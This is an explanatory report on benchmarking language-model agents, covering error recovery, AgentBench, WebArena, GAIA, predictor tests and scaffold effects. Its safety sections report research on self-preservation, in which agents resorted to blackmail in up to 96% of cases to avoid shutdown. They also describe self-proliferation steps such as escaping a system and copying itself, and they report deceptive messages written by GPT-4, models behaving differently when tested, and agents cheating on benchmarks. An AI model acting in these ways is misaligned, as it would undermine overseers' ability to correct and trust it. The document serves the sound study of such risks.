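The second assumption, that no mistake can be repaired, makes the formula too pessimistic. If an agent repairs a share *r* of its errors, the chance of success becomes

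*P* = [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]ⁿ

| Share of errors repaired | 50 steps at 95% accuracy | 50 steps at 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 61% |
| 32.8% | 18% | 71% |
| 54.8% | 32% | 80% |
| 90% | 78% | 95% |

The two middle rates come from *When to Intervene?* (2026), which reports that agents recovered without help from 66 of 201 errors in web tasks and 659 of 1,202 errors in OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer. The calculation still treats steps as independent and assumes that repairs need no extra steps, so it gives only a rough estimate of how much recovery matters.

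Agents recover from errors much more often when they can see that something went wrong. *Agent-Diff* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found that agents with access to documentation recovered from about 55% of errors in carrying out a command, but never recovered when they failed to attempt part of a task. Similarly, most agents in *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival world, eventually got past explicit error messages, but they left out steps that nothing reminded them to do.

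Static tests can measure a model's accuracy on single steps, but calculating its success on a whole task also requires knowing how much one error raises the chance of another and how many errors the agent repairs. Those two quantities can be measured only when the model continues from its own mistakes.

Data from longer tasks also suggest that the formula is too simple. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has measured how agents' success rates fall on tasks that take people longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that these results fitted reasonably well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. Under that model, an agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks should succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord took the fit as a sign that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

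In February 2026 he withdrew the constant rate. A new analysis by Gus Hamilton had found that the risk of failure declines during a task for every model. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, describes a curve that can be written as

*P* = 0.5^(*m*ᵏ)

where *m* is the task's length as a multiple of the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A constant risk means *k* = 1. Hamilton's estimates are about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For tasks twice as long as the 50% length, these values give success rates of 35% for agents and 41% for people, compared with 25% under a constant risk. A declining risk could mean that agents recover from some errors, but it does not prove it. As Ord had pointed out in 2025, mixing easier and harder tasks produces the same kind of curve.

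### Judging results instead of wording

Most multi-step tasks have more than one good solution. In the terminal example from AgentBench, the agent counted home directories with `cut` and `grep`. The command `awk -F: '$6 !~ "^/home/"' /etc/passwd | wc -l` gives the same number but shares almost no text with the agent's, so a grader that compared wording would mark it wrong. VirtualHome's overlap score had this weakness because it compared a household program with one reference program.

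HumanEval offered a better way to grade. OpenAI released the benchmark's 164 problems in 2021. It accepts any program that passes a problem's unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and check the outputs. When OpenAI instead scored programs by their textual similarity to a reference solution, wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones.

HumanEval is static, since the model writes each program once and sees no results. But agent benchmarks can apply the same principle to anything an agent changes. Scripts can inspect files or a database after the run, and *Agent-Diff* grades agents by comparing the state of the software before and after. Static tests of action handle alternative solutions less well. When Qin and colleagues ask a model for the next terminal command, they mostly require an exact match with the recorded one, so an equally good command can count as a failure.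 For questions with several reasonable answers, they use multiple choice.

Checking outcomes also has weaknesses. An agent can pass a test by a wasteful route. In *ASIWorld*, one agent made 468 rejected attempts to place buildings before succeeding with seven. A script may also miss damage it was not written to detect, or accept an incomplete result. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) cites an audit in which seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks had flawed tasks or graders. These are reasons to write better checks and keep the full record of each run. Comparing wording would not solve either problem, because it does not show whether a new route works.

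### Abilities that appear only in action

Safety researchers had a separate reason to test agents. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine capabilities that could contribute to very large harms, including cyberattacks, deception and long-term planning. Another of the nine, self-proliferation, involves a series of actions. For example, a model might escape the system it runs on, earn money, rent computers and run copies of itself on them. A model could describe each of these steps correctly and still fail to carry them out. It might also succeed only when given tools, so the paper recommends testing models both with and without additions such as external tools.

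*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) reports an early test of this kind by ARC Evals, which later became METR. The researchers wanted to know whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new problems. They built four simple agents by combining language models with tools, and gave each 12 tasks. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a computer's files to targeted phishing, which means tricking a particular person into revealing a password.

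The agents completed 9 of the 48 combinations of agent and task, all on easier tasks, and made partial progress on some harder ones. This was evidence that these particular agents could not survive and spread by themselves. It was weaker evidence about the underlying models, because a better scaffold or further training might have produced more capable agents. The paper also warned that the tests could not rule out such abilities in the next generation of models. METR later tested GPT-4o on a larger set of 77 tasks in 30 families, but described some of them as "toy" tasks and had chosen them partly because they were easy to work with.

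The ARC Evals tasks measured what agents could do when told to, which is different from what they tend to do. Many researchers have studied tendencies by asking models how they would behave. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are poor evidence about agents built from the same models. Their example is a model that could copy itself to avoid being replaced:

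| | Questionnaire | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | A short description stating that it will be replaced and could secretly copy itself | Messages about lunch, a fire safety policy, a folder of files, and an email mentioning an update |
| What it can do | Answer yes or no | Read and write files, run commands, send messages |
| What follows | Nothing | Each action changes what it sees next |
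| What shapes its reasoning | The question | Prompts, stored memory and earlier steps |

The questionnaire describes the moral problem and suggests the action. An agent would have to notice the email, connect it with its own situation and work out how to copy the files. A model's answers could therefore make it look more or less dangerous than it is as an agent.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also collect experimental evidence. In one study, models that usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried out the same requests as agents. In another, further training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. Both studies support the argument directly because they compare the two settings. In a third, agents from leading developers working in simulated companies resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases to avoid being shut down. This result is more striking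 but less relevant, because by itself it does not show what the same models would have said in a questionnaire.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary and the size of the gap an open question. Agent tests also require some generalisation, because a model may behave differently in another scaffold or when it recognises that it is being tested. The tests can also be dangerous, since a badly managed test of self-copying could produce real copies. During an evaluation of GPT-4, ARC used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker hired online. Shevlane and colleagues recommend isolating dangerous models and agreeing on safety procedures for tests. These problems limit what agent tests can establish, but models may also recognise questionnaires as tests, and questionnaires measure words instead of actions.

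### Agents already in use

People gave programs such as Auto-GPT real responsibilities before anyone had measured how well the programs handled them. Liu and colleagues open the AgentBench paper by calling the lack of a standard test a critical problem. *Igniting Language Intelligence* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) already sorted existing systems into autonomous agents, which pursue goals, and communicative agents, which interact with people or one another. In the same year, Guo, Jin and colleagues listed evaluating agents as one direction for future research.

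A test should resemble the way the model will be used. *Human-on-the-Bridge* lists failures that a static test can miss, such as leaving out a necessary tool call, inventing a tool call's result, or drifting from the operator's rules during a long run. A company that plans to let a model issue refunds needs to know how often these failures happen, which an MMLU score does not measure.

Real use is more varied than any benchmark, but relying on it instead of tests means that failures can harm people before anyone has counted the failures. Two companies' records are also hard to compare when their customers asked for different things. Shevlane and colleagues recommend combining tests before release with a gradual rollout and continued monitoring afterwards.

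This argument shows that agent tests are needed, but not that any particular benchmark meets the need. AgentBench included a digital card game and lateral thinking puzzles, which have little to do with tasks such as issuing refunds. Coding agents are now in everyday use, so the need for agent tests is greater than it was in 2023, and choosing realistic tasks matters more too.

### Can cheaper tests predict agent scores?

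Agent tests need many calls to the model for each result. AgentBench's main test set has 1,091 tasks but needs about 13,000 calls, roughly as many as MMLU needs. If a model gets half of the tasks right, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points if every call gave a separate result. For AgentBench's 144 terminal tasks alone, it is about 4 points. Agent tests also need working environments, which can fail for reasons unrelated to the model.

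A static test could therefore be useful even if it measures something different, as long as its scores predict how agents will do. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, tested this with 14 models, 19 non-agent benchmarks and four agent benchmarks. For each agent benchmark, their method works as follows:

1. It takes the scores of models that researchers have already run as agents.
2. It searches the non-agent benchmarks for questions on which those models' results best match their ranking as agents or best capture general differences between the models.
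3. It selects 100 questions and fits a formula that turns a model's answers into a predicted agent score.
4. A new model answers the 100 questions, and the formula predicts its score.

Song and colleagues checked the method by leaving out one model at a time, choosing the questions using the other 13, and predicting the left-out model's score. The rank correlation in the table is 1 if the predicted order of the models is exactly right and about 0 if it is no better than chance.

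| Agent benchmark | Type of task | Average error, in points | Rank correlation | Pairs of models ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Questions that require tools | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fixing bugs described partly with images | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | Writing tests that expose bugs | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |

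Song and colleagues estimate that running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified costs $1.19 per task, or about $600 for all 500 tasks. Most of the static questions cost less than two cents each. Running 100 selected static questions costs roughly a hundredth as much as running a random sample of the agent tasks that gives equally good predictions.

These results are consistent with the weak correlations that Qin and colleagues found. An overall MMLU score averages thousands of questions, many of which no longer distinguish between strong models. PACE uses the few questions that do and gives each its own weight.

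*AgentVQA* (2026) offers similar evidence for tasks that involve images. Its fixed questions on spatial planning ranked 12 models much as an interactive test did, with a rank correlation of 0.895. Its other categories correlated less with the interactive test, so the match depended on choosing questions about a skill similar to the one that test measured.

Questions can predict a model's score on a task well without measuring the same ability. Of the 100 questions PACE selected to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, 65 involve understanding images, although the bug-fixing task contains only text. These questions presumably work because the models that were good at them also happened to be good at fixing bugs. Training a model on visual puzzles could therefore raise its predicted score without making it better at fixing bugs. Song and colleagues warn that predictions may be less accurate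 for models unlike the ones used to select the questions.

PACE also depends on agent tests, because it needs real agent scores to choose its questions and fit its formula. All of those scores came from a single scaffold, so PACE cannot predict how a model would do in another one. It also predicts only the overall score, not which errors an agent makes or whether it repairs them. It is best used for frequent checks during training and for deciding which models to test in full. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* similarly supports running fewer tasks within agent benchmarks. Across eight benchmarks, small selections of tasks preserved the ranking of agents better than they preserved the agents' exact scores.

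### A predictor without goals

A more philosophical objection is that a text predictor is not the kind of thing that acts. Jacob Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that a model can learn to represent the beliefs and goals of the people who wrote its training text, because doing so helps it predict their words. "Simulators", a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, compared models such as GPT-3 to a simulator that can produce many characters without sharing any of their goals. On either view, there may be no single answer to what the model itself wants.

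Agent tests do not require the model to have wishes or intentions. Liu and colleagues define the agent's situation by its states, actions, observations and rewards, none of which refers to either. If an agent deletes a customer's records, the records are gone whether the model wanted this, was imitating a careless administrator or was only continuing a text. The test does need the loop between model and scaffold, because the model's command deletes nothing until the scaffold carries it out.

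Some safety researchers also define goals by behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young say that a system has a goal if describing it that way is useful for predicting what it will tend to do. In this sense, an agent has a goal if it keeps looking for new routes to the same result whenever one is blocked. The definition implies nothing about consciousness or what happens inside the network.

If "Simulators" is right, a different prompt could produce a different character, so the same model might be careful in one scaffold and reckless in another. Testers would therefore need to vary the instructions and the setting, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's argument also implies.

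A model's internal workings matter more when researchers use a test to predict how it will behave elsewhere. An agent may follow the rules in a thousand trials because its training made it reliable, or because it recognises tests and behaves differently in them. The trial results could be identical in both cases. Shevlane and colleagues therefore recommend studying how models work internally as well as how they behave.

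## AgentBench and the first general agent benchmarks

AgentBench, released in August 2023, tested 27 language models on the same agent tasks under the same rules. Its overall score combines very different kinds of task, and the way it combines them affects some of its conclusions. Two other benchmarks from that year, WebArena and GAIA, used different tasks and grading methods, and researchers have continued to report scores on both.

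### Eight environments

Liu and colleagues built five environments for AgentBench and adapted three existing ones.

| Group | Environment | What the agent does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Operating system | Runs commands in a Linux terminal | Success rate |
| Code | Database | Writes commands in SQL, a database language | Success rate |
| Code | Knowledge graph | Looks up linked facts about people, places and things | Overlap with the correct answers |
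| Games | Card game | Battles another team of fish | Wins and damage |
| Games | Lateral thinking puzzles | Asks yes-or-no questions to explain a strange story | Share of the key facts found |
| Games | Household (ALFWorld) | Finds, cleans and moves objects | Success rate |
| Web | Shopping (WebShop) | Buys a product that fits a request | Average reward |
| Web | Browsing (Mind2Web) | Chooses the next step on a saved web page | Share of steps right |

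The models received a description of each task, usually with a solved example, and had to write a thought and an action in the same reply. They got one attempt per task and could not learn from earlier failures or vote over several answers. Liu and colleagues chose this setup because it was the cheapest and most common way to run an agent. They relaxed the rules for two tasks, giving models five chances to produce a legal move in the card game and replacing badly formatted commands in the household task with the most similar permitted ones.

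### One task from each group

In one database task, the agent must find how many wins the football club Dunfermline Athletic has in a table of cup finalists. The prompt gives the table's name and column headings. Claude 2's first command failed because a column name contained spaces, and its second failed because the table's name also contained spaces. It used the error messages to correct both, and the third command worked. A program compares the agent's submitted answer with the stored one. If the task is to change the table, the program compares the final table with the one a correct command produces, so any command with the right effect passes.

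In the card game, each side has four fish with 400 health points each. The agent picks a fish and attacks, and the side with more living fish at the end wins. In one version, the agent can also guess the hidden type of an enemy fish, and a correct guess hurts the whole enemy team. The opponent is a simple program. The score is

reward = 0.7 × win rate + 0.3 × damage rate

where the damage rate is the damage dealt as a share of the enemy's total health. An agent that wins 60% of its games and has a damage rate of 80% scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.66.

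The browsing tasks come from Mind2Web, a dataset that Xiang Deng and colleagues released in June 2023. Several of them also worked on AgentBench. Annotators came up with tasks for real websites, such as adding the highest-rated course on a certain topic to a shopping cart, and recorded the steps they took to complete them. The dataset contains a copy of the page at each step. Because whole pages are too long for most models, a small trained network first picks out ten likely buttons, links or fields. The agent chooses among these in multiple-choice questions and decides whether to click, type or select an option. A step is correct only if both the chosen element and the action match the annotator's.

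Mind2Web is closer to a static benchmark than AgentBench's other seven environments because its saved pages cannot respond to the agent. The agent never has to deal with the results of its choices, and it loses credit for taking a different route that would have worked. AgentBench reports the accuracy of single steps on Mind2Web because even the best models completed fewer than 10% of whole tasks.

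### The overall score

AgentBench divides a model's score in each environment by the average score of all 27 models there, and then takes the mean of the eight ratios:

overall score = (1/8) × Σ *s*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ

Here *s*ᵢ is the model's score in environment *i*, and *m*ᵢ is the average. A model that matched the average everywhere would score 1. For GPT-4, the calculation is as follows:

| Environment | GPT-4 | Average of 27 models | Ratio |
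|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 42.4 | 10.8 | 3.93 |
| Database | 32.0 | 13.0 | 2.46 |
| Knowledge graph | 58.8 | 13.9 | 4.23 |
| Card game | 74.5 | 12.0 | 6.21 |
| Puzzles | 16.6 | 3.5 | 4.74 |
| Household | 78.0 | 13.0 | 6.00 |
| Shopping | 61.1 | 30.7 | 1.99 |
| Browsing | 29.0 | 11.6 | 2.50 |
| **Mean of the ratios** | | | **4.01** |

A plain average of the task scores would favour models that are good at shopping. WebShop gives partial credit for a purchase that is nearly right, so its scores are high, and it would supply 28% of the average model's total, compared with 3% from the puzzles. OpenChat-13B, for example, scored 46.9 on WebShop but zero on both the puzzles and the household tasks. Its plain average is higher than Llama-2-70B's (11.9 to 9.8), but its overall AgentBench score is lower (0.70 to 0.78).

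The weighting has the opposite problem, because it makes small differences in hard environments count for a lot. One point in the puzzles adds as much to the overall score as nearly nine points in the shop. Vicuna-13B found only 8% of the key facts in the puzzles, yet this supplied 31% of its overall score. The test set has just 50 puzzles, so a little luck can change a model's rank.

The score is also relative to the models of 2023. An agent with full marks in every environment would score about 10.1, and more than a third of that would come from the puzzles. GPT-4's score of 4.01 means it did about four times as well as the average of the models tested, many of which could barely do the tasks.

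### Commercial and open models in 2023

The eight commercial models averaged 2.15, and the 19 open models, whose weights anyone can download, averaged 0.51. The best open model, CodeLlama-34B, scored 0.96, lower than the weakest commercial model, an older version of GPT-3 that scored 1.25.

Some open models reportedly rivaled GPT-3.5 or even GPT-4 on other tests. Vicuna's developers, for instance, said their first version had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. A later 13-billion-parameter version scored 0.93 on AgentBench, 40% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 2.32. A model can apparently learn to write replies that resemble ChatGPT's without learning to act as well as ChatGPT does over many steps.

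The results do not show that open models are inherently worse agents, because Liu and colleagues lacked the computing power to test any with more than 70 billion parameters, and the developers of the commercial models had not disclosed their sizes. OpenAI's models may also have had a small advantage because they helped create some of the tests. GPT-4 wrote many of the terminal questions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo helped write the database tasks, on which it then scored highest (36.7%, compared with 32.0% for GPT-4). Such an advantage cannot explain the whole gap, since Anthropic's Claude models also did far better than the open ones.

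GPT-4 had the best score in six environments. It scored 78% in the household environment, but Verma and colleagues later measured 23.3% on similar ALFWorld games with the original ReAct prompt. The two tests used only 50 and 60 games, but a 55-point gap is far too large to be chance. The difference in prompts probably explains much of it, because AgentBench listed the permitted actions at every turn, while the ReAct prompt left the model to learn them from examples.

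### How the runs ended

Liu and colleagues recorded how each run ended. The table gives percentages for all 27 models together.

| Environment | Ended normally | Ran out of turns | Invalid format | Invalid action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 75.0 | 23.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Database | 37.9 | 8.0 | 53.3 | 0.0 |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1 | 67.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Card game | 51.2 | 0.0 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
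| Puzzles | 14.0 | 82.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Household | 13.1 | 22.1 | 0.0 | 64.1 |
| Shopping | 54.9 | 27.8 | 17.2 | 0.0 |
| Browsing | 56.6 | 35.0 | 0.0 | 8.4 |

The few remaining runs exceeded the short context of two older OpenAI models.

A run could end normally and still fail. In the terminal tasks, 75% of runs ended normally, but the average success rate was 10.8%, so most of the runs that ended normally gave a wrong answer or left the system in the wrong state. In the household tasks, the two figures were almost the same because the game ends by itself when the model reaches the goal.

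Running out of turns was the most common type of failure overall. This category also includes runs that the software stopped because the model kept repeating itself. In one household task, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to put a clean bar of soap on a countertop. It opened the first cabinet, found only a cloth and closed it. It then tried to examine the second cabinet without walking to it, so the game described the first one. The model wrote an apology, reopened the first cabinet and went on like this until the run ended. GPT-4 searched the cabinets, sinks and toilet in the same room and then tried to give up, but the game has no such action and returned "Nothing happens." GPT-4 then checked the countertop and found the soap there.

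Liu and colleagues see such failures as evidence of weak long-term reasoning and decision-making. The soap example supports this, but the limits on the number of turns also matter. An agent gets at most 15 actions to answer a knowledge-graph question that needs at least five, so a few mistakes can use up the rest. Running out of turns matters less in the puzzles, because the agent keeps credit for every fact it has found.

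**Invalid formats** were most common in the database task, where one badly formatted reply ends the run. In one case, GPT-4 correctly explained how to change a value in a table and gave a general template, but it left out the required label and never wrote the actual command. Liu and colleagues suggest that models fall back on patterns from their training. These are real failures, since a program cannot run an explanation, but a scaffold that asked the model to try again might have avoided many of them. The database scores therefore partly measure how well a model's habits fit one strict format.

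**Invalid actions** were most common in the household, where many models failed to choose from the long list of permitted commands.

Open models ran out of turns in 36.9% of runs, compared with 24.9% for commercial models. They also had higher rates of invalid formats (10.4% compared with 6.0%) and invalid actions (13.6% compared with 4.6%). Part of the gap between the two groups therefore came from how well they followed instructions, which developers can improve with further training.

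### Conclusions from a few pairs of models

Liu and colleagues also concluded that training on code and on high-quality alignment data can make models better agents. Alignment data here means examples that teach a model to follow instructions and reply helpfully. Their evidence comes from comparing related models:

| Model | Overall | Terminal | Shopping | Card game | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
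| Llama-2-7B | 0.34 | 4.2 | 11.6 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.50 | 4.9 | 25.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.56 | 9.7 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 6.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.77 | 4.2 | 25.3 | 26.4 | 0.0 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 0.56 | 3.5 | 43.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.93 | 10.4 | 41.7 | 0.1 | 8.0 |

CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on code, did much better than Llama 2 in the shop and worse in the card game. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that code training helps with fixed procedures but may harm general thinking. However, the extra training raised the overall score of the smaller model and lowered that of the larger one, and it made almost no difference in the terminal, where one would expect it to help most. The card game's test set also has only 20 entries, and a score of zero there may reflect illegal moves rather than poor strategy, since nearly half of the card games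 across all models ended with an illegal move.

Vicuna-13B, which is built on Llama 2 and trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT, scored 0.93, against 0.77 for the standard chat version of Llama-2-13B. Liu and colleagues attribute this lead to better alignment data. Without the puzzles, however, Llama-2-13B would lead by 0.88 to 0.74, and Llama-2-7B would lead Vicuna-7B by 0.39 to 0.37. GPT-3.5 Turbo hosted the puzzles and judged which key facts a model had found. Liu and colleagues report that these judgements were about as good as a person's, though GPT-3.5 Turbo was too generous on two other measures, especially to open models.

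A proper test would train the same model with and without the data. The later experiments on tool use did this, and in one of them, training on examples of successful tool use doubled a model's score. These experiments are much stronger evidence that the right training data improves agents.

### WebArena: working websites

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of web tasks, designed so that its sites respond to the agent but do not change between tests. It includes working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a platform for software projects and a system for managing an online store, all with data from real sites. It also has a map, a calculator, a notepad and reference works such as Wikipedia. Researchers run everything on their own computers and can reset it to the same starting state.

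The 812 tasks come from 241 templates. In some, the agent must find information, such as when the user last bought shampoo. In others, it must change something on a site, such as by posting a question on the forum about whether one needs a car in New York. To grade the forum task, a program finds the latest post, then checks that it is in the right section and contains the words "a car in NYC". For most information tasks, a program looks for an exact answer or required words. When an answer could take many forms, GPT-4 judges whether it means the same as the reference.

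Some tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop does not list, and the agent should say so. When the prompt included an instruction to stop if a task seemed impossible, GPT-4 wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the possible tasks and succeeded on 11.70% of all tasks. Without that instruction, its success rate rose to 14.41%, the best result in the paper, but it recognised 44% of the impossible tasks, down from 78%.

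Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170 tasks, averaging 110 seconds per task. Half of their failures came from misreading the request or leaving part of it out, so a more careful person could probably score higher.

### GAIA: short answers from the open web

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) criticised AgentBench for using closed environments, where a high score may only show that a model has learned particular commands. GAIA has 466 questions, which an assistant can answer using any tools, including the live web. Each question has one short answer, and a program checks that the assistant's answer matches it almost exactly.

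The questions have three levels of difficulty. One Level 1 question asks how many patients enrolled in a certain acne trial, according to a US government website. Level 2 questions usually take five to ten steps and several tools. One Level 3 question starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The assistant has to identify the smaller figure's astronaut group, find the member who spent the least time in space, and give that time in minutes.

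GPT-4 with plugins, which gave it tools such as a browser or a code interpreter, answered 15% of GAIA's questions. It answered no more than 30% of those at Level 1 and none at Level 3. Mialon and colleagues chose the plugins by hand for each question, so an agent that had to choose its own tools might have done worse. Auto-GPT, which chose its own tools, scored lower than GPT-4 without plugins on the first two levels.

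The human score of 92% correct comes from the annotators who checked the questions. Mialon and colleagues repaired or removed questions on which the annotators disagreed, which makes the answers more reliable but also favours questions that people find easy.

| | WebArena | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 812 requests on copies of websites | 466 questions with any tools |
| Can the agent change things? | Yes, for example by posting or buying | It only needs to find an answer |
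| Grader | Programs, with GPT-4 for some answers | Nearly exact match with one answer |
| Best first score | 14.4% | 15% |
| Human score | 78.2% | 92% |

WebArena's tests are easier to repeat because its sites stay the same. GAIA is closer to ordinary web research, but its questions can break when pages change or disappear. GAIA also cannot show whether an agent can safely make a purchase or edit a record.

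### Progress since 2023

On WebArena, the best agents have caught up with the students. Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues (2026) compare the results of *cotomi Act*, a web agent from the Japanese company NEC, with those of earlier systems. The second column of scores covers the 179 tasks they used for comparison with people.

| Agent | All tasks | Tasks with a human score |
|---|---|---|
| SteP | 33.5% | 40.8% |
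| OpenAI Operator | 58.1% | not reported |
| IBM's CUGA | 61.7% | 64.3% |
| OpAgent | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| cotomi Act | 75.7% | 80.4% |
| People | not reported | 78.2% |

Cotomi Act's lead over people is about four tasks, so the two are effectively level. Its score is also hard to compare exactly with the others because three annotators corrected mistakes in the automatic grading of its runs. However, the earlier systems had hints about how particular sites work, while cotomi Act had only explanations of the answer format.

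Better models account for only part of this progress. Oyamada and colleagues gave one model, Gemma 4 31B, an additional plain description of what had changed on the page since the last step, and its success rate rose from 40.6% to 53.3% on tasks from an audited version of WebArena. *Web$hell* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-Luna on 100 tasks from the audited version. The model averaged 54.7% in three existing browser scaffolds and scored 74.0% in one that also let it search and read pages as clean text, though this doubled the cost.

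Guo and colleagues similarly report in their 2026 survey that an agent using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat several larger models running in a standard scaffold. By contrast, *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed only 57 to 63 of 165 WebArena tasks in two settings with a limit of 25 steps, including successes that the automatic grader had missed.

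Sites also differ in difficulty. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026), which reached 71.2% overall, succeeded on 87.4% of the forum tasks but 55.9% of the map tasks.

GAIA scores have risen too. In October 2024, a system called Omne led the test set with 40.5%, according to *Long Term Memory* (2024). A year later, Claude Opus 4 had the best result in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), with 64.8% on the 165 public questions. That run cost $666, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.2% for $122. MiniMax reported 75.7% for its M2 model at about the same time. These figures are not fully comparable, because developers use different scaffolds and sets of questions. Some results also count a question as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, according to *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025). All of these models are at least a year old, so the best systems of late 2026 probably score higher.

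In 2023, the best models completed fewer than one in ten whole tasks on Mind2Web's saved pages. Researchers have since moved the benchmark to live websites. *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026) reports about 89% success on a set of 66 hard tasks, behind two commercial systems.

### The gap between open and commercial models since 2023

In AgentBench, GPT-4 scored about four times as high as the best open model, or three times as high in a plain average. The gap is now much smaller on web tasks. The top entry on Steel.dev's WebArena leaderboard, a February 2026 system that runs on the open model DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 74.3%. An open model can therefore support a leading agent, but the model itself may not be as good as the best commercial ones, because WebArena scores also depend heavily on the scaffold.

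*WebArena-Pro* (2026), a harder successor, allows a more direct comparison of commercial and open models. It has 300 tasks on 20 sites, including some with audio and video. In its first results, the commercial model Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 37.0% of tasks, while no open model exceeded 27.7%. In results from November 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open Gemma 4 31B tied at 30.3% when both ran in the same simple scaffold.

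Coding agents did about twice as well. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each reached 62.3% in its own developer's coding agent. Two Chinese models, Kimi 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max Prime, reached 60.3% and 55.7% in another coding agent. With 300 tasks, a two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

### Was AgentBench the first?

Liu and colleagues call AgentBench the first systematic benchmark of language models as agents across many environments. They also say it introduced the idea of evaluating language models as agents, but others had already evaluated them this way. The ReAct paper tested prompted models on ALFWorld and WebShop in 2022, and ARC Evals tested whether GPT-4 could act autonomously before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. Mialon and colleagues list several other 2023 tests of tool use, such as API-Bank and ToolQA. Liu and colleagues also mention InterCode, which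 tested models in terminals and databases at about the same time as AgentBench.

The narrower claim is reasonable. ARC Evals tested a few agents for dangerous abilities and did not try to rank the models on the market. AgentBench compared far more models, on more than a thousand tasks under common rules, and came with software that others could use to test new models. Even so, a survey by Guo and colleagues later in 2023 treated agent evaluation as a branch of safety testing, under the heading of risk.

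## Why agent scores can mislead

Developers usually publish an agent's success rate next to the name of a model, but the rate also depends on the scaffold, the number of attempts, the money spent and the grader. Any of these can change a score by more than the few points that often separate rival models. A model may also have seen the answers in training, or cheated during the test.

### The same model in different scaffolds

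In 2025 the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), led by Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Stroebl, compared nine models on nine benchmarks for coding, web tasks, science and customer service. Earlier results were little help because only two of these benchmarks had results for four or more of the models in the same scaffold. HAL used shared software that recorded every model call and its price. Its 21,730 runs cost about $40,000.

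The choice of scaffold affected both accuracy and cost. On Online Mind2Web, a set of web tasks, GPT-5 cost $171 to run in a scaffold called SeeAct. Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 in another scaffold, Browser-Use, although their success rates were within two percentage points of each other. Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, so testing with only one scaffold would have favoured one company's models.

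Scaffolds built for a single benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons on bug fixing and 9 of 12 on reproducing the results of scientific papers. Some of that advantage may disappear outside the benchmark. SteP, the leading agent on WebArena in mid-2024, contained procedures written for that benchmark's tasks. For instance, it opened a user's profile on the forum by adding a fixed ending to the web address, a method that would fail if the site changed its addresses.

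*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) recommends testing agents on hidden tasks to expose such shortcuts. The broader an agent's intended use, the more the hidden tasks should differ from the public ones. Only five of the 17 benchmarks examined in the paper had a suitable hidden set or a plan to make one. However, outsiders cannot check hidden tasks for mistakes.

Dividing the work between several agents can also change the result. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) varied the number and organisation of agents while keeping the tools, prompts and computing budget the same. Teams ranged from 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis to 70.0% worse on planning in a game. These are relative changes, so a fall in score from 50% to 15% would count as 70% worse.

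One remedy is to test every model in the same scaffold. The SWE-bench team did this for current models in February 2026 (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). This makes comparisons fairer, but it may not show what each model can do in the scaffold that suits it best. The scaffold also has to stay the same over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page notes a major upgrade to its scaffold in February 2026, so a higher score after that date may not come from a better model.

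*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* found, across 33 scaffolds, that agents' rankings are more stable than their exact scores when the scaffold changes. A leaderboard is therefore better evidence of which agent is stronger than of how much work an agent can do.

### Buying accuracy with more attempts

A language model's output is partly random, so a scaffold that detects failure can raise its success rate by trying again. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a system for programming competitions. It solved almost no problems with one try, more than 15% with 1,000 tries and more than 30% with a million.

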